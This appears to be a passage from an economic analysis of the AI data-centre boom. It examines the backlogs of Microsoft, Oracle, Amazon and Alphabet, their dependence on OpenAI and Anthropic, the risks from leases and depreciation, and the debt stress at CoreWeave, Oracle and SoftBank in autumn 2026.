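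Customers' orders make the commitments safer, because a company that has already rented out a data centre takes less risk than one that builds in the hope of finding tenants. The defence also leaves out other income that helps the companies, such as that from Google's advertising and Amazon's shops. But the $1.82 trillion is revenue, not profit, and has to pay for staff, power and existing data centres as well as the new contracts.

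There is good evidence that customers are using what the companies build. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast as Amazon could install it (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). He expects cloud revenue to grow by about 40% in each of the next two years. City AM quoted Matt Britzman as saying that cloud companies could still rent out six-year-old A100 chips, which suggests that AI equipment may keep earning money for longer than sceptics assume.

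The companies' weak point is their customers. OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the latest quarter, about 11% of the total, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion three months earlier. That is only about two months of OpenAI's business with Microsoft, so it is not a warning sign by itself. But OpenAI also promised in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. If OpenAI has used little of that so far, the commitment makes up as much as 37% of Microsoft's backlog.

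Oracle depends on OpenAI even more. If Oracle has delivered little of its $300 billion contract with OpenAI so far, the contract makes up about 45% of Oracle's $664 billion backlog. Spread over five years, it comes to $60 billion a year. OpenAI is also on course to pay Microsoft about $40 billion a year, which brings the total for the two suppliers to about $100 billion a year. Credit agencies don't expect OpenAI to make a profit until later in the decade, City AM reported, so it will have to raise much of this money from investors. If investors stopped funding OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle would lose revenue at the same time.

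Amazon is exposed to Anthropic as both a supplier and an investor. In its second-quarter results, Amazon reported $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mostly from its investments in Anthropic. That was almost twice its operating income of $27.5 billion. The gain on those investments brought in no cash unless Amazon sold some of its stake. A slump would reduce the value of that stake just when Anthropic might cut its spending on Amazon's cloud.

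Some orders also come from companies with close ties to the seller. Alphabet's backlog includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. Amazon listed Meta and Oracle among the companies that had signed new cloud agreements. A contract for Meta to buy cloud services from Amazon can count as a commitment for Meta and as backlog for Amazon. Meta's payments help Amazon pay its bills, but they bring no new money into the five companies as a group.

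### If demand falls short

If AI companies raised less money than they hoped, or if cheaper models let their customers do the same work with fewer chips, the technology companies would first cancel projects they had not yet signed contracts for. Microsoft could slow down fairly quickly, because about 75% of its capital expenditure now goes on short-lived assets such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier. But the chips it already owned would also lose value quickly.

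The leased buildings would keep opening. Under the lease described earlier, the company pays $1 billion a year for 15 years and records a liability of $10.4 billion. If it could sublet only half the space, at half the rent it pays for that space, it would receive $250 million a year and lose $750 million a year. It would write down its right to use the building by $7.8 billion, to about $2.6 billion, but its liability to the landlord would still be $10.4 billion.

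Writing down equipment a company has already paid for takes no more cash, but it reduces profits and equity. Alphabet has yet to deduct most of its spending from its profits. In the third quarter it bought $51.4 billion of property and equipment but recorded only $8.4 billion of depreciation, the share of equipment's cost charged against profit each period. If everything it bought that quarter lasted six years, those purchases alone would eventually add about $2.1 billion to its costs every quarter, and in a slump depreciation would rise while revenue fell.

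Alphabet's backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment reached $98.5 billion by the end of September. If enough tenants failed, Alphabet would also have to pay their rent while its own data centres were partly empty. The maximum payout equals about 55% of Alphabet's operating cash flow over the past year, but payments would be spread over many years and are very unlikely to reach the full amount.

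City AM concluded that, if demand disappoints, the risk will sit in "private credit vehicles and long-term leases". Different people would bear the loss in each case. Under a long lease, the technology company keeps paying and its shareholders bear the loss. The vehicle's lenders lose money only if the company fails, or if it can leave the lease and its guarantee does not cover the fall in value.

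Smaller firms that rent out computing power have less protection. A hyperscaler with idle data centres of its own has little reason to renew a contract with CoreWeave, so CoreWeave's lenders could lose money well before Microsoft's lenders do.

### CoreWeave, Oracle and SoftBank in the autumn

Investors began to worry in October about whether the companies could carry their debts. CoreWeave's bond prices collapsed mid-month, and market prices implied a more than 60% chance that it would default, according to The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom* (2026). CoreWeave had $72 billion of liabilities and ran 51 data centres. Several investors doubted that hyperscalers would need to keep leasing space from it.

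A default probability taken from market prices is usually higher than the real one, because investors also want to be paid for taking risk. Even so, 60% is extreme. Axios reported that in July, insuring Oracle's debt against default for five years cost a record 212 basis points a year, or $212,000 annually for $10 million of bonds. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, that price implied a default probability of about 3.5% a year, or 16% over five years.

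Investors also sold Oracle's bonds in October, but their prices fell less than those of CoreWeave's bonds. The cost of insuring the debt of SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, rose too. SoftBank had borrowed heavily to invest in its partnership with OpenAI, so it and Oracle are exposed to the same customer. Barclays found that the spread on risky AI debt had risen by more than 50% in six months.

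Permit problems were delaying a growing number of data centres. Such delays hurt these borrowers more than the largest technology companies, because a developer has to pay interest while it waits for a site to open, but a tenant like Meta generally pays no rent until then.

*The Business Times* asked whether CoreWeave, Oracle and SoftBank were simply weaker than the rest of the industry or early signs of deeper trouble. The bond sales that followed suggest they were simply weaker, since investors bought even Oracle's bonds despite its BBB- rating.
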